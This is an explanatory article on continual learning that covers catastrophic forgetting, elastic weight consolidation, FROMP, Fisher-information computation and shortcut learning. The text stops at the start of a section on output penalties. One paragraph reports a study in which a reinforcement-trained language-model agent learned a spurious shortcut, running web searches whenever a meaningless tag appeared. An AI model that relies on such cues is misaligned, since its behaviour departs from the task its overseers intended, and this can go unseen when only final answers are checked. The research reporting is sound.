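# Elastic weight consolidation and functional regularisation (FROMP) in continual learning, and why they fail against shortcuts

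## Learning tasks in sequence, forgetting, and shortcuts

Continual learning is the part of machine learning in which one model learns tasks in sequence, with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and functional regularisation of memorable past (FROMP) are two methods for training a neural network on new tasks without losing what it learned from earlier ones. EWC penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. FROMP stores a few examples from those tasks and penalises changes in the network's outputs on those examples.

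Elastic weight consolidation and FROMP are both designed to preserve a network's old behaviour as it learns new tasks. This is usually useful, but the network may have solved its first task with a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data but fails elsewhere. In that case, both methods may preserve the shortcut too.

### Two tasks, one network

Suppose a wildlife group wants a network that tells wolves from huskies in photographs. Task A is a batch of daytime pictures. The group trains the network on them, then has to delete them because the licence expires. A year later, the group gets task B, a batch of pictures of the same two animals taken at night with infrared cameras. The network should learn to classify the night pictures and still get the daytime ones right.

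With all the pictures available, the group could retrain the model from scratch. Companies tend to do this, although it takes a lot of computation, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a survey of the field by van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi. They add that continual learning can also be used without new data sources, to correct errors or biases found in a model after training.

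Training on task B alone is cheap, and it goes wrong for a simple reason. A network's behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$. Training measures the network's error on some examples, the loss $L(\theta)$, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After task A the weights sit at a point $\theta_A^*$ where the daytime loss $L_A$ is low. On task B every step follows the gradient of $L_B$, which contains no daytime pictures. The two tasks share the same weights, so a step that helps at night may undo something the daytime answers depended on, and nothing in $L_B$ goes up when that happens.

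McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one set of data after another and found that even a little training on the new set caused drastic losses on the old one. According to van de Ven and colleagues, Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986 that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen called the losses "catastrophic" because they were so much worse than human forgetting, and the problem became known as catastrophic forgetting. The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

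Large language models also forget. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on new data can degrade abilities from pretraining, and how the losses may extend to reasoning and safety behaviour.

Holding a network's weights fixed prevents forgetting but also stops the network from learning. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place these two failures at opposite ends of a continuum. A system with too much plasticity, or readiness to take in new behaviour, constantly loses what it had learned, while one with too much stability cannot learn anything new. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), who introduced EWC in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, produced both failures in one experiment. Their tasks all used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed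 order for each task. Training on a second task without any penalty ruined performance on the first. When they added a penalty that pulled every weight back towards its old value with equal force, the network forgot much less but could not learn the second task properly. EWC instead pulls hard on the weights that mattered for the old task and lightly on the rest.

### Three settings and the usual remedies

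The difficulty of continual learning depends a good deal on what information comes with an input at test time. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, distinguish these settings:

- In task-incremental learning the network always receives the identity of the task along with the input, as if each photograph came with a note saying "day" or "night".
- In domain-incremental learning the question stays the same while the inputs change, and no such note comes with them.
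- In class-incremental learning each task brings new classes, and the network must tell all of them apart, including classes it never saw side by side (wolves and huskies first, say, then foxes and jackals).

The wolf-and-husky example is domain-incremental. In general, a sequence is domain-incremental if the true rule, the relation between input and label that holds everywhere, stays fixed while shortcuts appear and disappear.

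The remedies for forgetting discussed here all add a term to the loss on the current task. Regularisation penalises changes from the old network, either in its weights (EWC) or in its outputs on chosen inputs (FROMP). Replay stores some labelled examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. FROMP also stores examples, but it keeps the network's outputs on them close to the old network's outputs, whereas replay trains the network towards their true labels.

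Joint training, on the data of all tasks at once, is less a remedy than a yardstick, because it gives up the constraint that makes the problem hard. Plain sequential training, with no protection at all, serves as the yardstick at the bottom. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias ran all of these on Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each. FROMP and replay could store 100 examples per class. The figures are average test accuracies, in per cent, over all five tasks at the end of training:

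| Training | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| FROMP | 99.1 | 84.9 | 77.4 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that recognised only the last two of the ten digits would score about 19.9. EWC comes close to joint training when task identity is available, but in the domain-incremental setting, where guessing scores 50, it beats training without protection by three points. If EWC preserves little old behaviour there, it can hardly preserve much of an old shortcut either, so a failure on such a benchmark may be ordinary forgetting.

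Cumulative training falls between replay and joint training, since it goes task by task but keeps all the earlier data. The wildlife group would train on the daytime pictures, then continue on day and night pictures together. In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) found that cumulative training ended well below joint training on exactly the same data in some of their experiments with shortcuts. They question the common view that cumulative training is the best a continual learner could do because, with all the data still in the training set, there should be nothing to forget.

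Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, raise a related doubt without planting any shortcuts. They split image collections at random into four chunks, trained a network on one chunk after another, and saved a copy after each, so that nothing the network had learned could be lost. A classifier that used the features of all four copies still did worse than one built on cumulative training. They attributed the gap to patterns that a network finds only when it sees the data together, which preserving what it learned earlier does not supply. Replay recovered some of these patterns. With about 15% of the old images stored, it roughly matched the saved copies, and with 30% it closed half of the remaining gap. Distillation, a relative of FROMP that also ties the new network to the old one's outputs or features, did no better than the saved copies.

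### Snow as a shortcut

Now suppose that every wolf in the daytime batch stood on snow and no husky did. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin set up this case in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They hand-picked 20 training photographs with that pattern and trained a simple classifier on features from an existing image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

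The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten of the students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, but that number fell to three after they saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction.

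Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, call it a spurious correlation when a feature irrelevant to the intended task correlates with the label in the data. (Some papers, including Busch and colleagues', call the feature a confounder.) The correlation leads to a shortcut only when a model relies on it to make predictions. A network could in principle ignore the snow in the photographs, but networks often use such features. The training loss rewards correct answers however the network reaches them, so the network tends to use a feature that is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant one.

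Ordinary testing does not catch this. It scores the model on a random part of the data that was set aside, but a random part of the daytime batch has the wolves on snow too. Snow appears in those pictures exactly when a wolf does, so a network that detects snow gets the same score as one that detects wolves. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simpler example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When they moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

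The worse model can even score higher on an ordinary test. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers, one trained on raw newsgroup posts and one on the same posts with many misleading features removed. The first scored higher on the ordinary test, 94.0% against 88.6%, but lower on a separate set of documents about religion, 57.3% against 69.0%.

### The unconfounded test

The remedy on the testing side is an unconfounded test, a test set in which the shortcut carries no information about the label. For the wolves and huskies this means photographs in which the same share $q$ of each animal stands on snow. A network that answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow is then right on a share $q$ of the wolves and $1-q$ of the huskies. With equal numbers of both animals its accuracy is

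$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ may be. A network that has learned to recognise the animals keeps its score.

Busch and colleagues built ConCon, a benchmark of synthetic images with three tasks that share one true rule, while each has its own shortcut. In one version, a network trained with replay scored between 99.6% and 100% on all three tasks at the end of the sequence, so by the usual measure of continual learning it had forgotten nothing. On the unconfounded test, however, it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. The same kind of network reached 97% when trained directly on unconfounded images, so the test itself was not too hard.

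An unconfounded test has a serious weakness, because someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can balance it out. Busch and colleagues imagine a biologist who notices a problem with snow in the pictures (in their version, the huskies have the snow) and asks friends for pictures with mixed backgrounds. The new husky pictures all carry a watermark. A test that balances only the snow would miss this new shortcut.

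Recent systems still learn shortcuts of this kind. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used reinforcement learning to train a language-model agent that could search the web or run code. They added a meaningless tag resembling a web-index marker to the factual questions in the training set, but not to the mathematics problems. They then tested the agent on school-level mathematics problems, for which a web search is no use. The agent searched on 40.1% of the problems when they had the tag and 0.9% when they didn't. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so checking only the final answers would have shown almost no sign of the shortcut.

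### Two questions about protecting an old network

Keeping old behaviour may also keep old shortcuts. The wildlife group's daytime network relies on snow, and the group now trains it with EWC or FROMP on night pictures, where snow is uninformative. Gu and Shi (2025), in *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, argue that if a penalty protects the weights that encode a spurious feature, the network may go on using that feature in later tasks. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it directly, because the first task contained no shortcut. The planted cue, a small magenta patch, appeared only in the second, where it seems to have hindered the continual learners more than it helped them.

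The other question is whether protecting a network's old behaviour, when that behaviour is sound, stops a shortcut from returning after the network has dropped it or someone has corrected it. Suppose the group discovers the snow problem, retrains the network on wolves in grass and huskies in snow, and confirms on an unconfounded test that it now relies on the animal. The next batch of pictures comes from a winter survey, with the wolves on snow again. Here the group wants to keep the old behaviour, and EWC and FROMP might be of real help.

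A model that stops using a shortcut may still retain it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, trained language models on sequences of classification tasks and measured forgetting in three ways. Forgetting looked severe when measured through the model's own output layer, but a fresh classifier fitted to the model's frozen internal features recovered nearly all of the old tasks. As they acknowledge, this probably overstates retention somewhat, because a new classifier can make up for features that have drifted. Their third measure, how well the features separate the classes without a trained classifier, fell in between. Still, even after plain sequential training, retraining the output layer alone closed about three quarters of the gap to joint training. Kim and colleagues did not study shortcuts, but if a snow feature survives a correction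 in the same way, training on the winter pictures would only have to reconnect it to the answer.

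## How EWC penalises changes to important weights

To use EWC in the wildlife example, the group would finish training on the daytime pictures and then store each weight's value and importance score. It could then delete the daytime pictures, because the penalty EWC adds during training on the night pictures requires only these numbers from the earlier training.

EWC can only work if some setting of the weights near the old one does well on both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this likely, because in a large network many settings give the same performance. They compared the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. A short derivation from probability theory gives the stiffness.

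### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

A classifier gives each possible label $y$ of an input $x$ a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct labels, which is $L_A(\theta) = -\log p(D_A|\theta)$ for the daytime data $D_A$ and $L_B(\theta) = -\log p(D_B|\theta)$ for the night data $D_B$.

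Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability of the weights once the data are known. If the two batches are independent for any fixed setting of the weights, then

$$\log p(\theta|D_A,D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) - \log p(D_B|D_A)$$

The best weights for both tasks maximise the left side. On the right, the first term is $-L_B(\theta)$, which we can compute using only the night pictures. The last term does not contain $\theta$, so it does not affect which weights are best. All the information from the daytime pictures is in the middle term, the posterior $p(\theta|D_A)$.

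Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it near the old weights $\theta_A^*$. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps. The function $-\log p(\theta|D_A)$ has a minimum at $\theta_A^*$, so its slope there is zero and its Taylor expansion starts with a quadratic term:

$$-\log p(\theta|D_A) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta_A^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta_A^*) + \text{constant}$$

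$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures how sharply the function curves upwards in each direction. A probability distribution whose logarithm is quadratic is a Gaussian, or bell curve. This one is centred at $\theta_A^*$ and is narrow in directions of high curvature. Statisticians call this Gaussian a Laplace approximation.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, which for a network with a million weights means a trillion entries. EWC therefore simplifies further. It replaces $H$ with $N_A F$, where $N_A$ is the number of examples in task A and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. The two roughly agree at a minimum where the network predicts the old labels almost perfectly. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of $F$, one number per weight, and treats every entry for a pair of different weights as zero. Finally, an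 adjustable strength $\lambda$ takes the place of $N_A$. The loss on the new task becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{A,i}^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, $\theta_{A,i}^*$ is its value at the end of task A, and $F_i$ is its Fisher information on task A.

According to Huszár, the penalty is a quadratic proxy for the old task's loss, so minimising the sum of the penalty and the new task's loss simulates training on both tasks at once. EWC uses this penalty in place of the daytime pictures. The penalty is lowest at the weights the old network had learned, even if that network relied on snow.

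### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has only two weights, with old values $(1, 3)$ and Fisher values $(10, 0.1)$. The new task's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(\theta_1-3)^2+\theta_2^2]$, so on its own it would move the weights to $(3, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\theta_1-3)^2+\theta_2^2\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[10(\theta_1-1)^2+0.1(\theta_2-3)^2\right]$$

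Setting the derivative for each weight to zero gives

$$(\theta_1-3)+10(\theta_1-1)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1=\tfrac{13}{11}\approx 1.18$$

$$\theta_2+0.1(\theta_2-3)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_2=\tfrac{0.3}{1.1}\approx 0.27$$

The important weight covers 9% of the distance to the value that the new task favours, and the unimportant one covers 91%.

If both weights instead get the same penalty, 5.05, the average of the two Fisher values, they end at about $(1.33, 2.50)$. If the Fisher values describe the old task correctly, its loss rises by 0.56, slightly more than the 0.54 under EWC. The new task is left mostly unlearned, with a loss of 4.53 compared with 1.69 under EWC.

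The result also depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$ the weights end at about $(1.00, 2.73)$, so even the unimportant weight hardly moves. At $\lambda = 0.01$ they end at about $(2.82, 0.00)$, and the penalty barely protects the old task.

### Computing the Fisher information

The Fisher information of weight $i$ has an exact definition:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_A^*}(\cdot|x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y|x)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big|_{\theta=\theta_A^*}\right)^2\right]$$

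EWC computes the importance of weight $i$ from inputs to the old task. For each input, it draws a label from the old network's predictions and squares the rate at which that label's log probability changes with weight $i$. The importance is the average of these squares over labels and inputs.

A model with one weight makes this concrete. Let it say "wolf" with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "husky" otherwise. The derivative of the log probability is $1-p$ for "wolf" and $-p$ for "husky", so the average square is

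$$F = p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

The original paper did not explain how to compute the Fisher values in practice, and the code that people have since put online does it in several ways. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared them:

- The exact version goes through every possible label of every example and weights each squared derivative by the label's probability. It needs a separate gradient for each class, which is slow when there are many. A cheaper variant does the same for only 500 examples.
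- The sampled version draws a single label per example from the network's predictions. It is right on average, but noisier.
- The empirical version uses only the true label. If the one-weight model is 99% sure of "wolf" and the animal is a wolf, this gives $(1-p)^2 = 0.0001$, about a hundredth of the exact value.
- The batched version also uses true labels, but it adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. Two examples with gradients of 1 and −1 then contribute nothing, whereas squared separately they would contribute 2.

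Van de Ven suspects that the batched version, the crudest of these, is also the most common, since the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use it. He tested each version 30 times on Split CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs divided into five tasks of two classes each. The network always received the task's identity. The accuracies below are for the best $\lambda$ he found for each version.

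| Fisher computation | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| Sampled | 83.8 | 817 |
| Empirical | 83.3 | 817 |
| Batched | 83.4 | 667 |
| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

He concludes that exact computation is substantially better, and that it is better to save time by using fewer examples than by simplifying the computation in other ways. This advice takes little effort to follow, but the evidence for a difference in accuracy is fairly weak. The exact version leads the empirical one by 1.6 points, with standard errors of about 0.7 on each figure. Every version beats unprotected training by about 14 points or more. On Split MNIST, all the versions scored about 99%.

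The choice of how to compute the Fisher matters more for $\lambda$. On Split MNIST, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. A researcher who copies $\lambda$ from another paper but computes the Fisher differently could get almost no protection against forgetting, or a network that cannot learn new tasks, and wrongly conclude that EWC is at fault.

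### More than two tasks

When a third task C arrives, Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose keeping the weights close to both their values after A and their values after B, using either two separate penalties or one penalty equal to their sum.

Huszár objects that this counts task A twice. In an example with one weight, task A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, task B has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-2)^2$, and the Fisher values and $\lambda$ all equal 1. Training on A gives $\theta = 0$. Training on B with EWC's penalty then gives $\theta = 1$, which is also the best compromise between A and B. But for task C, the separate penalties centred on 0 and 1 add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at 0.5. Task A counts once through its own penalty and again through B's, because A's penalty had already moved the centre of B's penalty from 2 to 1.

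Applying the Laplace approximation consistently leads Huszár to a single penalty around the most recent weights, with the Fisher values added up:

$$L(\theta) = L_C(\theta)+\sum_i \frac{S_i}{2}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{B,i}^*)^2, \qquad S_i = \lambda_B F_{B,i}+\lambda_A F_{A,i}$$

In the example, $S = 2$ and the penalty is $(\theta-1)^2$, which matches the combined loss on A and B up to a constant. The single penalty also needs less storage. It keeps one set of old weights and one set of Fisher values however many tasks there have been, while separate penalties need a set of each for every task.

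Huszár also describes a way to keep separate penalties without the bias, by shifting their centres (to 0 and 2 in the example). One can then revisit an old dataset by dropping its penalty and training on the data as if they were new. A running sum of Fisher values does not allow this, because it does not keep each task's contribution separate.

He repeated the objection in a letter to the journal that had published EWC, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (2018). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Huszár*, answered that the penalty was empirically valid. In their view, his assumptions hold for simple linear regression but not for complex tasks, where the penalty has to be judged by experiment. The one-weight example does work out exactly only because its losses are quadratic, but the original derivation of EWC rests on the same quadratic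 approximation, so the reply supports the method's results better than the argument for separate penalties. Huszár acknowledged that the bias might not show up in experiments, since researchers can offset it by giving later tasks a larger $\lambda$.

Online EWC uses a running sum in which older tasks gradually fade. In the form that *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) gives, the importance after task $n$ is

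$$\tilde F^{\,n} = F^{\,n}+\gamma\,\tilde F^{\,n-1}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain sum. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a task's Fisher values shrink to about 35% of their original size after ten more tasks. This makes it easier for the network to learn new tasks, but protects the oldest ones less.

Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, compared EWC with online EWC on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The network learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five, without task identity. EWC ended with 5.8% accuracy over all classes and online EWC with 16.1%. With the classes split into 20 equal tasks, the scores were 5.3% and 6.3%. Online EWC did better in both cases, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain comes from avoiding the double counting and how much from the fading.

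### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on the shuffled-pixel digits, where penalising changes to every weight equally had failed. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on three tasks in turn, making 20 passes through each task's data and not using it again afterwards. With EWC, the networks learned each new task and kept their accuracy on the old ones.

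Kirkpatrick and colleagues also compared EWC on a longer sequence of tasks with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. Earlier work had got reasonable results with dropout on two shufflings at most. They tried 50 random combinations of settings, and further helped dropout by returning the network after each task to the weights that had done best on the earlier data. Dropout still broke down as the tasks accumulated, while the error with EWC grew only modestly. On Split MNIST without task identity, however, EWC barely beats unprotected training.

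They also measured how far the tasks' Fisher matrices overlapped, to check whether the tasks used the same weights. When two tasks differed only in a shuffled square of 8 by 8 pixels in the middle of the image, they depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the square was 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the early layers used different weights for each task, but the layers near the output still shared theirs. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) later found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that most forgetting also happens in those last layers. They trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five. Resetting the last layers to their old values restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the early layers restored much less. Strengthening EWC's penalty reduced how much the internal features changed during the second task,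 especially in the last layers.

The other experiment in the original paper used Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues randomly picked sets of ten games from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to human level when trained on each game alone. The agent played the games in random order and returned to some several times. The researchers scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10, and averaged the totals over ten sets of games with four runs each. The agent's total stayed below 1 without EWC, but it learned several games when EWC was added, though it did not match ten separate networks.

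Besides EWC, the agent had a module that identified which game it was playing and, for each game, some reserved weights and a short-term store of recent play. EWC protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice. The gap between agents with and without the penalty is still good evidence that the penalty prevents forgetting, but the agent's results also depended on these other components.

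### Where the approximation breaks down

To find out why the Atari agent fell short of separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game. The agent scored higher when the noise was concentrated on weights with low Fisher values than when it was spread evenly, so the Fisher values identify important weights. The researchers then added noise only to weights that, according to their Fisher values, should not have affected the score at all. The score still dropped as much as it had with the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights, so EWC had underestimated the importance of some weights.

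One possible source of such errors is that EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose a network's output depends only on the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$, so that all four entries of its Fisher matrix are 1. If both weights rise by 1, the full matrix gives a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+1)^2 = 2$, but the diagonal gives only 1. If one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the output doesn't change and the full penalty is 0, but the diagonal still gives 1. If a thousand such weights all rose by 1, the diagonal penalty would be a thousandth of the full one.

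Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found nearly this situation in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They trained a model small enough that they could compute its whole Fisher matrix, and took gradients for 1,024 examples at each of nine noise levels. The gradients mostly lay along a single direction, especially at high noise. The diagonal approximation's relative error was close to 1.0 at every level, the same error as replacing the whole matrix with zeros.

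Their remedy is to keep that one direction. If $\mu$ is the average gradient on the old task and $c$ a scaling factor computed from the same gradients, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,c\left(\mu^\top(\theta-\theta_A^*)\right)^2$$

This is a rank-1 Fisher, a matrix built from a single vector. It takes as little compute and memory as the diagonal, and it does not penalise weight changes at right angles to $\mu$.

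Wang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, divided into 20 tasks of 50 classes each. They also tried both penalties together with distillation on images the old model had generated. The scores are Fréchet inception distances, which measure how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Forgetting is the average rise in that distance between learning a task and finishing the sequence.

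| Training | Final distance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal EWC | 86.1 | 34.2 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 48.5 | 15.2 |
| Joint training | 11.7 | – |

A better Fisher estimate alone was not enough to make EWC work well. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks having no overlapping solutions for the penalty to guide training towards. Distillation seems to create that overlap, and the improved penalty clearly helps only when distillation is added. The argument for the rank-1 form relies on how diffusion models handle noise, so there is no reason to expect it to suit classifiers.

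The penalty also fails when the old network is very confident. In the one-weight model, if training on wolves has taken $\theta$ to 5, $p$ is about 0.993 and the exact Fisher value is 0.0066. If a new task then moves $\theta$ to −5, the quadratic penalty at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.33, while the loss on a wolf rises by 5. With the empirical Fisher, the penalty is only 0.002. The Fisher value correctly reflects that the loss is almost flat around $\theta = 5$, but it does not capture the steep slope further away. Yet the derivation needs near-perfect predictions on the old task to justify using the Fisher.

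Small Fisher values would do no harm if they were all small by the same factor, since a larger $\lambda$ would make up for it. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports a penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the data loss when the Fisher was computed from the fully trained model. The researchers instead computed it at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. But they squared the gradients of whole batches, and the gradients of individual examples within a batch tend to cancel near a minimum, which may explain some of the shrinkage. Computing the Fisher early also means that it measures the importance of weights in a model that has not finished learning.

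A larger $\lambda$ cannot correct uneven shrinkage. With the empirical Fisher, an example whose correct label the old network gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ contributes in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a picture classified correctly with 99% confidence counts one hundredth as much as one at 90%. The pictures that the network has learned best therefore do the least to protect its weights, although later training can still make the network misclassify them. Two papers from 2026 try to fix this.

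Liu and Chang's method, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of the network's raw output scores, but only while computing the Fisher. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. In the one-weight model at 99% confidence, the contribution to the Fisher rises from 0.0001 to 0.98. In the ImageNet test with 50 initial classes and ten groups of five, EWC-DR raised final accuracy from EWC's 5.8% to 58.9%. With 20 equal tasks, it raised accuracy from 5.3% to 17.2%. Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, one of the libraries that van de Ven criticises for squaring batched gradients, so the EWC they compared against may have been weaker than it needed to be.

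*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) instead divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output. In the one-weight model, every example then counts as 1, whatever the network's confidence. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also means that an example with an extremely small gradient still contributes little. The division also stops mislabelled examples, which have large gradients, from dominating the importance scores.

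Wiest chose $\lambda$ on separate validation data and ran ten orderings of the classes in ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The new version beat ordinary EWC by 2.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 3.1. The two performed about equally on a sequence of language tasks. Earlier tests, which reported the best configuration found for each method, showed a much larger gain in image segmentation, where the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 9% to 47%. In those tests, EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below ordinary EWC's 59.8%. Confidence can distort the Fisher, but how much a correction helps varies a lot with the task and the network.

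With either correction, the importance scores still describe the network at only one point, $\theta_A^*$. As Wiest notes, a weight's effect on the output can change once the other weights have moved, but the stored scores stay the same. The scores are also averages over the old data, so a weight that matters a great deal for a few inputs can get a low score.

A large shift in the data makes this worse, since the weights must move further. Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, trained a model to reconstruct brain scans from one group of patients after another, ending with scans of brain tumours. They measured forgetting as the loss of reconstruction accuracy on earlier groups, in decibels. With single-channel scans, EWC lost 10.2 decibels, compared with 5.9 for training with no protection and 0.03 for a method that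 froze selected parts of the network. But on a measure of structural similarity, EWC did about as well as the others on the same scans. The weights may have left the region where the penalty is meaningful, although that would more easily explain why EWC did no better than unprotected training than why it did worse.

### Current uses

EWC remains a standard baseline for new methods and is also used in applied work. *SynSAM* uses it to keep an image-segmentation model's earlier abilities while adapting it to prostate scans, and *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* applies it to networks that predict steering angles. Much of its appeal is that it stores no old data. *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, a review, describes methods of this type as attractive for devices with limited resources, but adds that they break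 down as tasks become less alike.

Researchers have also used the penalty to limit the side effects of deliberate forgetting. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) aims to remove the influence of certain recordings from a model when the rest of the training data are no longer available. It estimates the Fisher from the recordings to be forgotten, rescales it, and uses the penalty to preserve the rest of the model's knowledge. By contrast, *A Long-Time Series Forecast Method for Wind Turbine Blade Strain* keeps a set of representative past samples and adds EWC because such a set tends to miss unusual cases at the edges of the old data.

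## How FROMP holds outputs steady on stored examples

EWC keeps a network's weights near their old values in the hope that its predictions will stay the same. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020), who introduced FROMP in *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, argue that it is better to hold the predictions steady directly, because only they matter. To use FROMP, the wildlife group would keep a few dozen daytime pictures and, while training on the night pictures, penalise any change in the network's predictions for the daytime ones. The group can do this only if the licence lets it keep some pictures.

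### Why penalise outputs instead of weights

Networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, if two hidden units swap places along with all their connections, every weight involved may change a lot while the output stays the same.

Rescaling has a similar effect. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$, so that its output is $abx$. It has learned $a = b = 1$ from one example at $x = 1$, with half the squared error as its loss, so both weights have a Fisher value of 1. If the weights move to $(2, 0.5)$, the output stays the same for every input, but EWC's penalty at $\lambda = 1$ is 0.625. If they move to $(1.5, 1.5)$, which is closer to the old weights, the output at $x = 1$ rises from 1 to 2.25, but the penalty is only 0.25. Using the whole Fisher matrix instead of only its diagonal would give the second move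 the larger penalty, 0.5 compared with 0.125, but it would still penalise the first move, which doesn't change the output.

Titsias, Schwarz and colleagues (2019) give another reason in *Functional Regularisation for Continual Learning with Gaussian Processes*. Many continual learners have separate output weights for each task on top of features that all tasks share. When training on task B changes the features, the output weights stored for task A no longer fit them, even if those weights have not changed. A penalty on weights can therefore pull them towards obsolete values.

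Pan and colleagues show that variational continual learning (VCL) can be unreliable. VCL stores a Gaussian distribution over the weights after each task and penalises departures from it. They trained a small network on five tasks, each sorting points in the plane into two classes. FROMP reached 99.6% accuracy on the training data, against 99.7% for joint training. VCL reached 68% on its own and 92% with stored examples, but the second figure had a standard deviation of 10 points because only one run in five went well. Giving VCL the examples that FROMP had picked did not help (85%, with a standard deviation of 14 points). Pan and colleagues did not run EWC on this problem.

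The simplest way to penalise outputs is to add up the squared changes over all the old data:

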